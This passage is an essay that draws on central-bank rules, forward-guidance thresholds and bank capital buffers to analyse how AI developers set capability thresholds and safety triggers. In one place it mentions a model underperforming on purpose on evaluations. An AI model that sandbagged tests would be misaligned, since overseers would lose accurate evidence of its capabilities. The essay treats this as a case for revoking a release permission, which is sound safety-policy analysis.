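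Another reply is to judge a rule only by the losses that a better policy could have avoided, a measure often called regret. The rule with the lowest average loss produces losses at most 26 percent above the lowest possible in each model, while the worst-case rule's loss is 89 percent above it in the backward-looking model. Under this measure, a model has more influence on the choice of rule if ignoring it would add a lot to losses. That seems a better reason to give it weight than that it predicts high losses whatever the policy.

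Neither reply makes probabilities unnecessary, because leaving a model off the list gives it a probability of zero. For example, a developer that considers only three ways its AI system could cause harm is in effect assuming that the system could not cause harm in any other way.

### Rules that need no natural rate

Orphanides and Williams asked whether a central bank could do without estimates of natural rates altogether. They studied a family of rules that can be written as

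i = a·i₋₁ + (1 − a)(r̂ + π) + b(π − 2) − c(u − û) − d(u − u₋₁)

In this formula u is the unemployment rate, u₋₁ is its value last quarter, and r̂ and û are the bank's estimates of the natural rates of interest and unemployment. The 2 is the inflation target. If the true natural rates are r* and u*, mistakes in the estimates move the interest rate by

(1 − a)(r̂ − r*) + c(û − u*)

With a = 1 and c = 0, both terms vanish. What remains is a rule in changes, or difference rule. With the coefficients that worked best in their main model, it is

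i = i₋₁ + 0.35(π − 2) − 5.96(u − u₋₁)

If the interest rate is 4 percent, inflation is 3 percent and unemployment has just fallen from 5.0 to 4.9 percent, the rule gives a new interest rate of 4 + 0.35 + 0.60 = 4.95 percent. The bank can apply the rule without judging whether 4.9 percent unemployment is too low.

They compared three rules in their main model, which is partly forward-looking and partly backward-looking. The loss again counts unstable inflation, unstable unemployment and abrupt changes in the interest rate. "Expected errors" are those a bank would make if it had exactly the right statistical model and lacked only later data. These errors are typically 0.66 percentage points for the natural rate of unemployment and 1.44 for the natural rate of interest. Comparisons between methods suggest that actual errors could be twice as large.

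| Rule | Perfect estimates | Expected errors | Twice as large | Three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the estimates | 1.23 | 4.71 | 15.16 | 32.58 |
| Allows for expected errors | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.71 |
| Ignores the estimates | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 |

Ignoring the estimates raises the loss by 19 percent if they are perfect, but the loss more than triples if a bank trusts them and the errors are as large as expected. If the bank considers only these two rules and these two possibilities, it should trust the estimates only when it is at least 93 percent sure they are perfect.

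In the middle row, a bank that responds weakly to its estimate (c = 0.23, compared with 1.83 for the trusting rule) does slightly better than one that ignores it, until the errors are about 1.5 times as large as expected. Most of the gain over the trusting rule comes from no longer relying heavily on the estimate.

The trusting rule does so badly because its errors build up in inflation. Janet Yellen calculated in comments published with the paper that, under this rule, each percentage point by which the bank underestimates the natural rate of unemployment leaves inflation about 7 points above target for as long as the mistake lasts. Orphanides and Williams also simulated a shock like that of the 1970s, in which both natural rates rise by 1.5 points over two and a half years and the bank is slow to notice. Under the trusting rule, inflation rose nearly 7 points and was still almost 3 points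 too high after seven years. Under the difference rule, inflation still rose at first but came back down much sooner.

### What the difference rule still assumes

A rule that doesn't use natural rates avoids errors in estimating them, but it makes the bank more dependent on how the economy works. In a backward-looking model, even a difference rule tuned to that model had a loss of 5.13. The rule that relied on estimates of natural rates had a loss of 2.19 when the estimates were perfect and 2.53 with the expected errors. It did worse than the difference rule only when the errors were about three times as large as expected.

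Yellen also worried that a difference rule would encourage policymakers to keep raising interest rates while looking for signs that the economy was slowing. The committee had done this in the winter of 1994–95, and because rates act slowly, it could easily have gone too far. Yellen had found Taylor's rule a useful check because it implied that about 6 percent was enough. Policymakers can use a rough estimate of the right level like this one to decide when to stop.

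Jonathan Parker, the other commentator, thought economists should improve their estimates before giving up on them. Parker pointed to a method based on the age of the workforce, which gave nearly the same estimate of the natural rate in real time as it did later.

Difference rules do not remove the need for a starting point, either. If the rule is added up over many quarters, it becomes

i = i₀ + 0.35 × (sum of past inflation misses) − 5.96(u − u₀)

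where i₀ and u₀ are the interest rate and unemployment rate when the bank adopted the rule. The bank in effect treats its starting position as roughly right. If it was wrong, inflation misses the target, the misses accumulate in the middle term, and the interest rate gradually corrects itself.

The main difficulty in copying the rule for AI is that catastrophic harm gives no regular signal, like inflation, that could be used to correct a mistake. Suppose a developer starts with tier 1 safeguards at a capability index of 130 and adds one tier for every 10-point rise, so it reaches tier 3 at 150. It never has to say where the dangerous level lies. But if its model at 130 already needed tier 2, the developer is one tier short at 150 and will still be one tier short at 170. A developer could add a term for reported misuse, which might work for common kinds of cybercrime but would come too late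 for a first biological attack.

A less ambitious lesson carries over better. Orphanides and Williams found that a central bank does much more harm by underestimating the size of its errors than by overestimating it, so a bank unsure of that size should act as if it were larger than its best guess. A developer unsure of its standard error should likewise set a wider safety margin. In the earlier example, a developer that acted at a 5 percent chance of a crossing needed a margin of 6.6 points when the standard error was 4. If the standard error is equally likely to be 2 or 6, the average is still 4, but the developer needs a margin of 7.7 points.

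### When the bank changes its own model

Central banks also replace their models. Robert Tetlow and Brian Ironside, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, examined 30 versions of the staff's main model, stored between 1996 and 2003, and worked out the best Taylor-type rule for each. The model's behavior changed substantially over those seven years, and so did the best rule. They advised against taking supposedly optimal rules on faith, and thought earlier research had been too optimistic about how robust simple rules are.

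This is a harder test than a set of textbook models, because policymakers at the same institution believed each vintage at the time.

AI developers could run a similar check if they kept old versions of their risk models. Suppose a company's January analysis implies that an AI model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 on some test, and its July analysis lowers that score to 45. A trigger at 55 would have looked prudent in January but is 10 points too high under the July analysis, while a trigger at 40 is low enough under both. Two versions are too few to base a trigger on, but a dozen would show how much the company's estimates tend to change.

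### Three triggers under two theories

A toy calculation shows how a rule for AI could be tested under different theories. Suppose a developer trains 100 AI models, and 20 of them exceed a fixed threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. On one theory, compute determines what a model can do, so the 20 models above the threshold are dangerous and the 80 below it are harmless. On the other theory, better algorithms have made 20 of the models below the threshold dangerous too.

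The developer also has a capability test that flags 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones. As in earlier examples, a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 19.

| Trigger for safeguards | Loss if compute decides | Loss if algorithms have improved | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability estimate alone | 84 | 158 | 158 |
| Training compute alone | 0 | 380 | 380 |
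| Either one | 8 | 82 | 82 |

If algorithms have improved, the "either" trigger catches all 20 large models by their compute. The test misses 4 of the 20 small dangerous models, which adds 76, and wrongly flags 6 of the 60 harmless ones, which brings the total to 82.

Acting on either signal, compute or the test, gives the smallest worst-case loss. It does slightly worse than acting on compute alone if compute determines whether a model is dangerous, but the developer would have to be more than 97 percent sure of that theory to prefer compute alone. Having two signals also protects against a fault in one of them. If a poor scaffold made the test miss every dangerous model, the worst-case loss would be 766 when acting on the test alone and 386 when acting on either signal.

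All these numbers are invented, and the ranking depends on which theories are included. A trigger that responds to any signal is also robust only when false alarms do little harm. Suppose we add a third theory, on which none of the 100 models is dangerous, and treat a false alarm as being as bad as a miss. The worst losses become 14 for the test alone, 20 for compute alone and 28 for either one, so using either signal goes from the best choice to the worst.

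### Compute thresholds

Legislators like compute because developers can measure it and calculate it before training begins. For the usual kind of language model, it is roughly 6 times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, but below the 10²⁶ threshold at which California's SB 53 applies.

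These lines determine which models the law covers and are not estimates of where a model becomes dangerous. The EU law comes close to the "either" trigger because the Commission can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities are comparable.

Algorithmic progress undermines a fixed line. In the example in Anthropic's policy, algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take 10²⁵ in about two years, and a law with a line at 10²⁶ would no longer cover the models it was written for. In general, the line has to fall according to

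compute line after t years = original line / gᵗ

where g is the yearly gain in efficiency. But nobody observes g directly. If regulators assume 3 and the truth is 5, after two years they have lowered a line of 10²⁶ to 1.1 × 10²⁵, while dangerous models need only 4 × 10²⁴. The regulators can measure the compute exactly and still have the wrong line.

Training compute also leaves out what happens after a model is trained. Users can give the finished model more computing time for each task, and developers can train a small model on a large model's answers. Both raise capability without bringing a model's own training compute much closer to the threshold.

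Developers can also use compute to decide when to test again. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Anthropic's early policy used a fourfold increase. Such a rule resembles a difference rule because developers need to know only how much has changed since the last test, not how close the model is to danger.

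The rule works best if the developer counts algorithms as well as hardware. At Anthropic's illustrative pace, hardware and algorithms each multiply effective compute by 3 a year, so it doubles every 3.8 months. A developer that tracked only its hardware would wait 7.6 months for a doubling, by which time effective compute would have risen fourfold. But counting algorithms requires an estimate of their progress, which the rule was supposed to avoid.

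*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* raises the more basic objection that OpenAI could not know it was testing often enough, because a 1.5-fold increase might unexpectedly unlock a dangerous ability. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that superhuman AI could cause human extinction, though the views are their own. Frequent tests and a safety margin solve most of the problem if abilities grow smoothly, but no fixed interval is safe if they sometimes jump. The retesting rule therefore holds up when the threshold is unknown, but not when developers are wrong about how smoothly abilities grow.

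### Whether anybody knows the bounds

Collman and colleagues think this false confidence affects the frameworks as a whole. Engineers can estimate how bad a bridge failure might be, and even the worst would not kill a billion people. With frontier AI, they argue, nobody knows the limits of what could happen. Yet the frameworks list foreseeable dangers, set a threshold for each, and treat the remaining risk as small enough to accept. The essay examines five frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025 and finds that none gives the level of risk that would remain after the safeguards or the likelihood that a test would miss a dangerous ability.

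Their best example concerns persuasion. Anthropic said in its March 2025 policy that highly persuasive AI was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments. It also promised a compelling case that no unevaluated threat posed a substantial risk. It is hard to see how a company could make that case about a danger it says is poorly understood.

They also rewrite several of the companies' sentences to show what is missing. Where Google DeepMind refers to models that "pose risks of severe harm", they insert "we assess to" before "pose". The added words matter because a framework can respond only to the company's assessment, so a wrong assessment leaves the model without the safeguards it needs.

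In the Hansen-Sargent example, the calculation works only when θ is greater than 1. If θ is smaller, the opponent can make the loss arbitrarily large whatever the bank does, so every policy has an infinite worst case and the method cannot rank them. Worst-case reasoning therefore needs some limit on how wrong the model might be. Collman and colleagues say that nobody has a sound basis for setting that limit for frontier AI, and that a company whose estimated risk exceeds the expected benefits should stop.

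A defender of the frameworks can answer that a framework can be useful without bounding every risk. It commits a company to specific safeguards when specific signs appear, and those safeguards help even if other dangers remain. Some critics also overlook how the frameworks already allowed for error. Anthropic's 2025 rule, for example, was to assume a model had crossed a threshold unless the company could show that this was unlikely, which gave real protection against missed capabilities. And if an unlimited worst case is a reason to stop, it is also a reason to reject any policy for which somebody can describe an unlimited disaster, perhaps including a pause that lets a less careful developer take the lead.

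The defense shows that an incomplete framework can be better than none, but not that the remaining risk is acceptable. Collman and colleagues ask companies to publish their estimates of total risk, the reliability of their safeguards, the balance they accept between false alarms and misses, and how much risk they are willing to leave. The researchers acknowledge that some of these numbers would be guesses.

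A single figure for total risk, including unknown dangers, could give false precision because it would depend on the same incomplete list of models. This concern is much weaker for publishing the chance that a test misses a known ability. A developer can estimate that chance by training a model to have the ability, giving the model to testers who don't know it has the ability, and counting how often they find it.

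## Announced thresholds in central banking

The Taylor rule moves the interest rate smoothly, while AI frameworks add safeguards in steps. Central bankers have mostly avoided rules with steps, but since 2012 they have announced a few numerical thresholds to guide interest rate decisions. Bank regulators have also tied a capital requirement to a number.

### The Federal Reserve and 6.5 percent unemployment

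By December 2012 the Federal Reserve had held its interest rate near zero for four years, and unemployment was still almost 8 percent. It could hardly cut the rate further, so it tried to bring down longer-term borrowing costs by promising to keep the rate low. The promise would hold at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5 percent, officials expected inflation of no more than 2.5 percent one to two years ahead, and the public's long-term inflation expectations stayed stable. The Fed had never before publicized such a specific economic objective, according to *Fed ties rates to joblessness; 6.5% is target* (Appelbaum, 2012).

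The Fed had previously tied low interest rates to a date, most recently the middle of 2015. An economist quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Fed to tie interest rate to job gains* called this approach "self-defeating" because it gave employers no reason to start spending soon. A threshold also lets the public work out how economic news will affect interest rates. Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Richmond Fed, cast the only vote against the decision (Federal Reserve, 2012). He objected to the bond purchases and to how the committee had described the conditions for low rates.

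Thirteen of 19 Federal Reserve officials expected the first rate rise in 2015, according to projections released with the decision. Unemployment fell below 6.5 percent much sooner, in April 2014, partly because many people had stopped looking for work and so no longer counted as unemployed. Inflation was still below 2 percent. The Fed had anticipated this and promised in December 2013 to keep the rate near zero until well after unemployment fell below 6.5 percent. In March 2014 it dropped the threshold and said it would consider a wide range of information. It first raised the rate in December 2015, when unemployment was 5 percent. This was in the year most officials had expected, but 20 months after unemployment fell below the level they had chosen as a signal.

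### The Bank of England and 7 percent unemployment

In August 2013 the Bank of England promised not to raise its interest rate above 0.5 percent at least until unemployment fell from 7.8 percent to 7 percent. According to City A.M.'s *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016*, that would take about 750,000 more jobs, and the Bank's forecasts implied that a rate rise was unlikely before the second half of 2016.

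Central Banking's *Turning forward guidance into 20:20 vision* explains that the Bank's policy committee left a margin by setting the 7 percent threshold about half a percentage point above its own uncertain estimate of the sustainable unemployment rate. The committee also hoped to learn what that rate was by letting unemployment fall. A central bank can run this kind of experiment because inflation rises gradually and the bank can respond, but an AI developer cannot safely find a threshold for biological weapons by going past it.

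The Bank of England's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2013) list three "knockouts", any of which would void the promise:

- The committee thought it more likely than not that inflation would be 2.5 percent or higher 18 to 24 months ahead.
- The public's expectations of inflation over the medium term were no longer stable enough.
- The Bank's separate committee for financial stability judged that low interest rates posed a significant threat to the financial system.

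The first knockout depends on a forecast and specifies how likely the event has to be and how far ahead to look. Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which the company can meet by "expecting" a doubling in the pace of progress, doesn't specify a probability or a time horizon.

Spencer Dale, the Bank of England's chief economist, argued in a September 2013 speech (republished by the Bank for International Settlements) that an unemployment threshold was particularly helpful because nobody knew how productivity would develop. If each worker produced more, the economy could grow for a long time before unemployment fell to the 7 percent threshold. If productivity stayed flat, employers would have to hire more people to meet demand, and unemployment would reach the threshold sooner.

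Productivity did stay flat, the economy grew faster than expected, and unemployment fell below 7 percent in about six months instead of three years. In February 2014 the Bank replaced the threshold with a promise to use up the economy's spare capacity before raising rates, and then to raise them only gradually. It estimated this spare capacity at 1 to 1.5 percent of output. The Bank had therefore replaced a statistic published every month with an output gap, which nobody can observe. It left rates unchanged until August 2016, when it cut them, and did not raise them until November 2017, when unemployment was 4.3 percent.

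Investors seem to have believed the revised promises. In its March review, BIS (2014) reported that they now expected American and British interest rates to rise several months later than they had previously thought, although unemployment was falling faster than forecast.

### Thresholds and triggers

Neither central bank broke its promise by not raising its rate when unemployment passed the announced number. Economics Online's *Forward guidance* notes that the Bank of England had been careful to call 7 percent a threshold and not a trigger. Passing a threshold in this sense requires officials to review their policy, which they may leave unchanged, while passing a trigger requires them to act. The knockouts were not triggers either. The Bank of England's *BoE provides explicit guidance regarding the future conduct of monetary policy* (2013) states that there was "no presumption" that breaching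 one would lead to an immediate rate rise.

Both banks avoided a mistake by treating their thresholds as prompts for a review rather than triggers for a rate rise. If 7 percent unemployment had been a trigger, the Bank of England would have raised its rate in the spring of 2014, more than three years before it thought the economy was ready. But a review depends on the judgment of the people who carry it out, and they can use it to put off an unwelcome decision.

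As written, most capability thresholds in AI frameworks are triggers, because a model that reaches the level must have the listed safeguards. In practice, the company's own judgment about whether the model has reached the level works much like a review. A trigger makes more sense for safeguards that do little harm if unnecessary, and a review before a long pause in development. During its review, the Bank of England left its rate low, which was a safe default because it could raise the rate a month later. A developer reviewing a possibly dangerous model should hold back the release, because it may not be able to undo any harm.

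Knockouts could be useful for the permissions that frameworks give, such as Google DeepMind's go-ahead for models that have reached none of its levels. A developer could declare in advance that such a permission lapses, even before the next scheduled assessment, if outside users get much higher scores than the developer did, if researchers find that the model underperformed on purpose, or if a serious case of misuse is discovered. This suggestion rests on the comparison with central banking, not on evidence about AI.

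### The Federal Reserve's conditions of 2020

The 2012 and 2013 thresholds were reached too early. The Federal Reserve's next set of conditions may have made it act too late.

In August 2020, after a decade in which inflation had mostly been below 2 percent, the Fed decided to aim for 2 percent on average over time. This meant accepting inflation somewhat above 2 percent after a period below it. In September it announced that it would keep its rate near zero until employment reached the maximum level the economy could sustain, inflation reached 2 percent, and inflation was on track to exceed 2 percent moderately for some time. The Fed gave no number for employment. Its officials' median forecast was that inflation would reach 2 percent only in 2023, and 13 of 17 expected no rate rise before 2024.

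Inflation on the measure the Fed targets passed 2 percent in the spring of 2021 and was about 6 percent by the end of the year. In December, with unemployment at about 4 percent, the Fed's rate-setting committee acknowledged that inflation had exceeded 2 percent for some time but still expected to wait for maximum employment before raising rates. The Fed raised its rate in March 2022 and had taken it above 4 percent by December. It also went back to deciding from meeting to meeting, and in August 2025 it dropped its strategy of making up for past low inflation.

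Critics argue that the conditions kept the Fed from acting ahead of inflation, and point out that all of them had to hold at once. Suppose inflation is 4 percent and output is 2 percent below potential. The Taylor rule gives a rate of 1 + (1.5 × 4) − (0.5 × 2) = 6 percent, because high inflation outweighs the weak economy. Under the 2020 conditions, the rate stays near zero until employment has recovered, however high inflation goes.

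The main defense of the Fed's announced conditions is that its forecasts were wrong, and that officials who believed them would have waited under any rule. In June 2021, officials expected inflation to fall to 2.1 percent in 2022. Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, added that borrowing costs rose before the Fed raised rates. The interest rate on two-year government bonds rose from about 0.25 to 0.75 percent in the last months of 2021, which he compared to two ordinary rate rises. The committee had also kept the right to change course if risks emerged, so the conditions never strictly bound it.

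The forecasts probably explain most of the delay in 2021. The conditions better explain the last few months, when the committee could see that inflation was far above 2 percent but was still waiting for employment to meet its condition. Raising rates a few months earlier would probably not have lowered peak inflation by much, since a rate rise takes a year or more to have its full effect.

AI frameworks also often set several conditions that must all hold. Anthropic met its AI research threshold in 2026 by a route with three such conditions, concerning the pace of progress, its cause and its likely future. If all three are true and assessors recognize each one 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, they will recognize that the threshold has been crossed only 0.8³ = 51 percent of the time.

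### The countercyclical capital buffer

The closest parallel to a capability threshold comes from bank regulation. Banking crises often follow lending booms, so regulators make banks hold extra capital, called the countercyclical capital buffer, when lending looks excessive, and let them use it in a crisis. The buffer and AI safeguards both protect against rare and very harmful events, and both are expensive to put in place. In both cases, the decision about when to require the protection depends on an estimate that may be wrong.

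The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), from the body that writes the Basel rules, describes how to calculate a suggested buffer. Regulators add up the debts of households and non-financial companies, divide by a year's economic output (GDP), and compare the result with its long-run trend:

credit gap = credit-to-GDP ratio − trend

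If debts are 156 percent of GDP and the trend is 150 percent, the gap is 6 points. The trend comes from the Hodrick-Prescott method, which is also commonly used to estimate output gaps. The setting used for credit makes the trend much less flexible, because credit cycles last several times as long as business cycles.

The suggested buffer is zero up to a gap of 2 points and reaches its maximum of 2.5 percent at a gap of 10. In between it rises in a straight line:

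buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8

The buffer is a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and other assets with the riskier ones counted more heavily. At a gap of 6 points, the suggested buffer is 2.5 × 4 / 8 = 1.25 percent. A bank with $400 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another $5 billion of capital.

Now suppose that economists, with several more years of data, conclude that the gap was only 1 point. The guide would have suggested no buffer, so the $5 billion was unnecessary. Banks normally get up to a year to raise the capital, but that delay gives regulators little protection against the error because most of the correction comes later. In US data, the typical revision to the gap was 5.4 points in total but only 1.5 points within the first year.

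In *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time* (2011), Federal Reserve Board economists Edge and Meisenzahl compared the gap a regulator would have calculated in each quarter from 1980 to 2010 with the gap calculated from the whole period. With the Basel method, the typical revision was 84 percent as large as the typical variation in the final gap, and the two estimates had opposite signs 27 percent of the time. As with output gaps, the revisions came mainly from the end-of-sample problem rather than corrections to the data.

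The errors were mostly false alarms. Edge and Meisenzahl assumed that a regulator would require the buffer whenever the gap was in the highest tenth of its past values. The gap was still in the highest tenth in hindsight in only 40 percent of those quarters. But the real-time estimates caught 91 percent of the quarters that later looked excessive.

One false alarm would have come at the end of 2001, just as the United States was coming out of a recession. A buffer of 2 percent would have left US banks $24 billion short of capital. Edge and Meisenzahl estimated that banks would have cut lending by between $45 billion and $141 billion in response. The cut would have reached the higher figure if banks had also built up an extra cushion of their own, and inflation-adjusted bank lending would then have shrunk in 2002 instead of staying flat. Interest rates on loans would have risen only modestly.

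These costs are serious, but they do not by themselves show that regulators should ignore the gap. By the formula for a yes-or-no trigger, a signal that is right 40 percent of the time is worth acting on if a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and a banking crisis could easily be that much worse than a year of weak lending. Edge and Meisenzahl also did not try to measure the buffer's benefits, and a gap that looks high in hindsight is not the same as a crisis.

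### The reply from the Bank for International Settlements

In the same BIS review that covered the interest-rate promises, the economists Mathias Drehmann and Kostas Tsatsaronis replied that critics were using the wrong test. They argued that the gap should be judged by how well it predicts banking crises, because regulators need a warning before a crisis and do not need to know the true trend of credit.

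One study compared six indicators, including the credit gap, house prices and economic growth, in 26 countries from 1980 to 2012. It scored each indicator by roughly the chance that the indicator is higher in a random quarter before a crisis than in a random ordinary quarter. A useless indicator scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The credit gap was the best single indicator two to five years before a crisis. Closer to the crisis, the share of income that borrowers spend on servicing their debts did better.

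They also found that, more than a year ahead, the gap calculated in real time gave a better warning than the gap calculated with hindsight. This is a strong answer to Edge and Meisenzahl, because it means an estimate can change a lot and still have been useful when regulators needed it. Drehmann and Yetman (2021), in *Which Credit Gap Is Better at Predicting Financial Crises?*, later took up a similar dispute with the economist James Hamilton, who argues that nobody should ever use the Hodrick-Prescott method.

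The gap still has well-known weaknesses. If a lending boom lasts long enough, the trend catches up with it and the gap closes while the danger remains. In the Netherlands the gap was at warning levels from 1998 to 2004, but the crisis came in 2008. Changes in how statisticians compile the data can also distort the gap. When Japan changed its credit series in 1998, the ratio jumped by about 10 points, and Drehmann and Tsatsaronis calculated that such a jump affects the gap for more than 20 years unless somebody adjusts the older data. AI testers face the same problem whenever they replace a test suite.

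The BIS defense is that an indicator can give good warnings even though its estimates keep changing. AI developers cannot yet show this for a capability test, because there has been no AI catastrophe to predict. Even banking crises are rare enough that Drehmann and Tsatsaronis had to pool 26 countries to test their indicators, since most countries have had no more than two crises since 1980.

### Guided discretion

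The Basel Committee never wanted regulators to follow the guide mechanically. It conceded in 2010 that the guide "does not always work well in all jurisdictions at all times". One reason is that the gap can widen because the economy shrinks. If debts are 150 percent of GDP, exactly on trend, and GDP falls by 4 percent, the ratio rises to 150 / 0.96 = 156.25 percent without anybody borrowing more. The guide then gives a buffer of 1.3 percent at the start of a recession, when banks should be lending more.

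Regulators therefore use what ECB (2019), a bulletin of the European Central Bank, calls guided discretion. They calculate the guide, look at other data, and use their judgment. The Bank of England, for example, adopted 18 core indicators. Regulators must publish the gap regularly and explain how they reached their decision, but the gap does not have to be the main reason for it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) keeps this approach.

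Raising and lowering the buffer can also call for different indicators. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis found that the credit gap was best for deciding when to raise it, but that credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, were better for deciding when to lower it. Spreads react as soon as a crisis begins, while lending can keep growing for some time.

Judgment could have prevented some of the false alarms that Edge and Meisenzahl found, but they doubted that it would prevent all of them. A regulator who mistakenly believed in late 2001 that risks were building might have demanded more capital despite the recession. Regulators who rely on judgment can also fail to raise the buffer when they should, because raising it is unpopular during a boom and nobody can prove at the time that it is necessary.

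AI companies already use a lot of discretion, but they have no common guide. A regulator could require every developer to publish the same few test results, calculated in the same way, and could suggest a level of safeguards for each range of scores. A company could depart from the suggestion if it explained why. Outsiders could then compare its decision with the guide, even if the guide was often wrong. This proposal is also an inference from the comparison with central banking, and it would work only if the test results were related to the danger.

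### A buffer for normal times

Many regulators have since come to rely less on the gap by requiring a buffer even when risks seem ordinary. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) counts at least 17 jurisdictions that have adopted this approach or are doing so. Their normal buffer levels range from 0.5 percent in Greece to 2 percent in Britain, Sweden, the Netherlands and Poland. *Informing the positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer using stress test data* (Caccavaio, Cascini and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach as increasingly common in the euro area and beyond.

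A regulator can release a capital buffer only if banks already have one. Regulators who wait for signs of risk before requiring a buffer may miss a growing risk or recognize it too late for banks to raise the capital. Some shocks also have nothing to do with lending. The Bank of England released its buffer after the 2016 vote to leave the European Union and again in the Covid-19 pandemic, and no credit gap could have predicted either event.

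In some countries, the normal buffer comes on top of whatever the regulator adds in a boom. In others, banks meet part of the same requirement earlier, so the total at the peak does not change. According to Finadium's *ECB and ESRB urge “positive neutral” approach to countercyclical capital buffers*, European authorities that use the approach do not expect higher requirements at the peak. The table applies simplified versions of both designs, and a single-step rule, to the gap of 6 points that economists later revise to 1.

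| Rule | Buffer at a gap of 6 | Buffer at a gap of 1 | Excess due to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% whenever the gap is above 5 | 2.5% | 0% | 2.5 points |
| Basel guide | 1.25% | 0% | 1.25 points |
| 1% plus the Basel guide | 2.25% | 1% | 1.25 points |
| Basel guide, but never below 1% | 1.25% | 1% | 0.25 points |
| Basel guide, but never below 2% | 2% | 2% | 0 |

With a minimum buffer of 2 percent, the error makes no difference, because the estimate affects the buffer only when the gap is above 8.4 points. But banks then have to hold the 2 percent even in years when they turn out not to need it.

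Regulators still have to decide how large the normal buffer should be. Most base it on stress tests, which simulate a severe recession, or on losses from past crises. The Dutch central bank started from the €12 billion that the country's banks lost at the worst point between 2007 and 2016. With these methods, the regulator has to estimate how bad a crisis could be but does not have to know whether one is coming.

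A baseline for AI would be a set of safeguards that every model above some easily measured size must have, whatever its test results. Security for the weights and monitoring for obvious misuse are good candidates because they help against many kinds of danger, including ones nobody has thought to test for. Developers would then use capability estimates only to decide what to add. One of the regulators' reasons does not apply to AI, because banks need a buffer they can use up in a crisis, whereas a developer in a crisis would want to keep its safeguards and probably strengthen them.

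The sloping part of the Basel schedule is harder to copy. A developer could have staff review more of a model's suspicious conversations as its estimated capability rises, from none at a score of 80 to all of them at 100. If the estimate fell from 92 to 86, the share reviewed would fall from 60 to 30 percent, and no single score would switch the review fully on or off. But safeguards may not scale the way capital does. Half the capital absorbs half the losses, but half a safeguard may give much less than half the protection. If a filter checks a random half of all requests, an attacker who tries three times has an 87.5 percent chance of getting at least one request through unchecked. Grading therefore suits safeguards such as limits on the number of customers with access or the depth of security checks on them, while filters are better applied to every request or not used at all.

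## Revising an estimate, moving a threshold and changing the response

When the Bank of England dropped its 7 percent unemployment threshold in 2014, outsiders could see that it had changed its rule rather than the data, because a separate office publishes the unemployment figures. An AI developer usually produces the estimate, sets the capability threshold and writes the rule for what happens when the threshold is crossed, so outsiders can find it hard to tell which of these has changed.

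Suppose a company announces in June that it must hold back a model until stronger safeguards are ready, then releases it in July without them. Customers see the same release whether the company has learned that the model is less capable than it thought, raised the threshold, or decided that it can release models past the threshold without those safeguards.

### Telling the changes apart

Orphanides and van Norden found out why output gap estimates change by altering one thing at a time. An outsider can do the same with two versions of a company's policy. In this invented example, the company retested its model in July, raised its threshold and rewrote its rule:

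| What the outsider assumes | Estimate | Threshold | Past the threshold, the company must | Release without new safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything as in June | 103 | 100 | wait for safeguards | No |
| Only the evidence is new | 101 | 100 | wait for safeguards | No |
| Only the threshold is new | 103 | 105 | wait for safeguards | Yes |
| Only the rule is new | 103 | 100 | publish a risk analysis | Yes |

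Either of the other changes would have allowed the release, but the new test would not have. The company would therefore be giving the wrong reason if it cited the new test to explain the release.

A company that revises an estimate should have new evidence, and applying the old policy to that evidence should produce the new decision. If the evidence comes from a better testing method, the company should apply the method to its older models too. A method that lowers the estimate only for the model awaiting release deserves suspicion.

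An outsider can check whether a threshold has moved by classifying the company's past models, and a few hypothetical borderline ones, under both the old and new definitions. If any model is classified differently on the same evidence, the threshold has moved, even if the company calls the edit a clarification. A threshold can become looser even when its number falls, as happened when the British government changed its inflation target in December 2003 from 2.5 percent on one price index to 2 percent on another. Inflation was about 2.5 percent on the old index and 1.3 percent on the new one, so the same economy went from on target to well below it.

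To check whether the response has changed, the outsider can imagine a model that is past the threshold under both versions and compare what each requires the company to do. Promising not to deploy the model is very different from promising to report on it, even if the threshold is worded identically.

These tests show what changed but not whether the change was justified. A threshold should move if, for example, many more people start trying to misuse AI. To judge a company's reason for a change, it helps to ask whether the reason would be just as good if the company's best model were far from the threshold.

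### Why a sincere promise can fail

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a well-meaning government can have good reason to abandon its own best plan, even if it has learned nothing new. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain. Its best plan is to announce that it will never build flood defenses there. But if people build anyway, its best choice is then to protect them. People can foresee this, so they build. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

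Their argument also applies to inflation. In a simplified version, x is the number of points by which inflation exceeds the target, and xᵉ is the excess that people expected when they agreed on wages. If inflation turns out higher than they expected, labor is cheap and firms hire more people. The central bank's loss is

x² − 4(x − xᵉ)

The first term is the harm from inflation and the second is the benefit from the extra jobs.

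| | Bank hits the target | Bank goes 2 points over |
|---|---|---|
| People expect the target | 0 | −4 |
| People expect 2 points over | 8 | 4 |

The bank promises to hit the target, which would give a loss of 0. Once people have agreed on wages, however, it does better by going 2 points over. People expect this and ask for higher wages, and going over is still the bank's best choice. The bank ends up with a loss of 4 and no extra jobs, which is worse than if it had been unable to break its promise.

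The argument has five premises:

1. The promise is valuable because other people act on it.
2. They act before the promise falls due, and cannot easily undo what they have done.
3. After that, the promiser does better by doing something else.
4. Nothing stops the promiser from choosing again.
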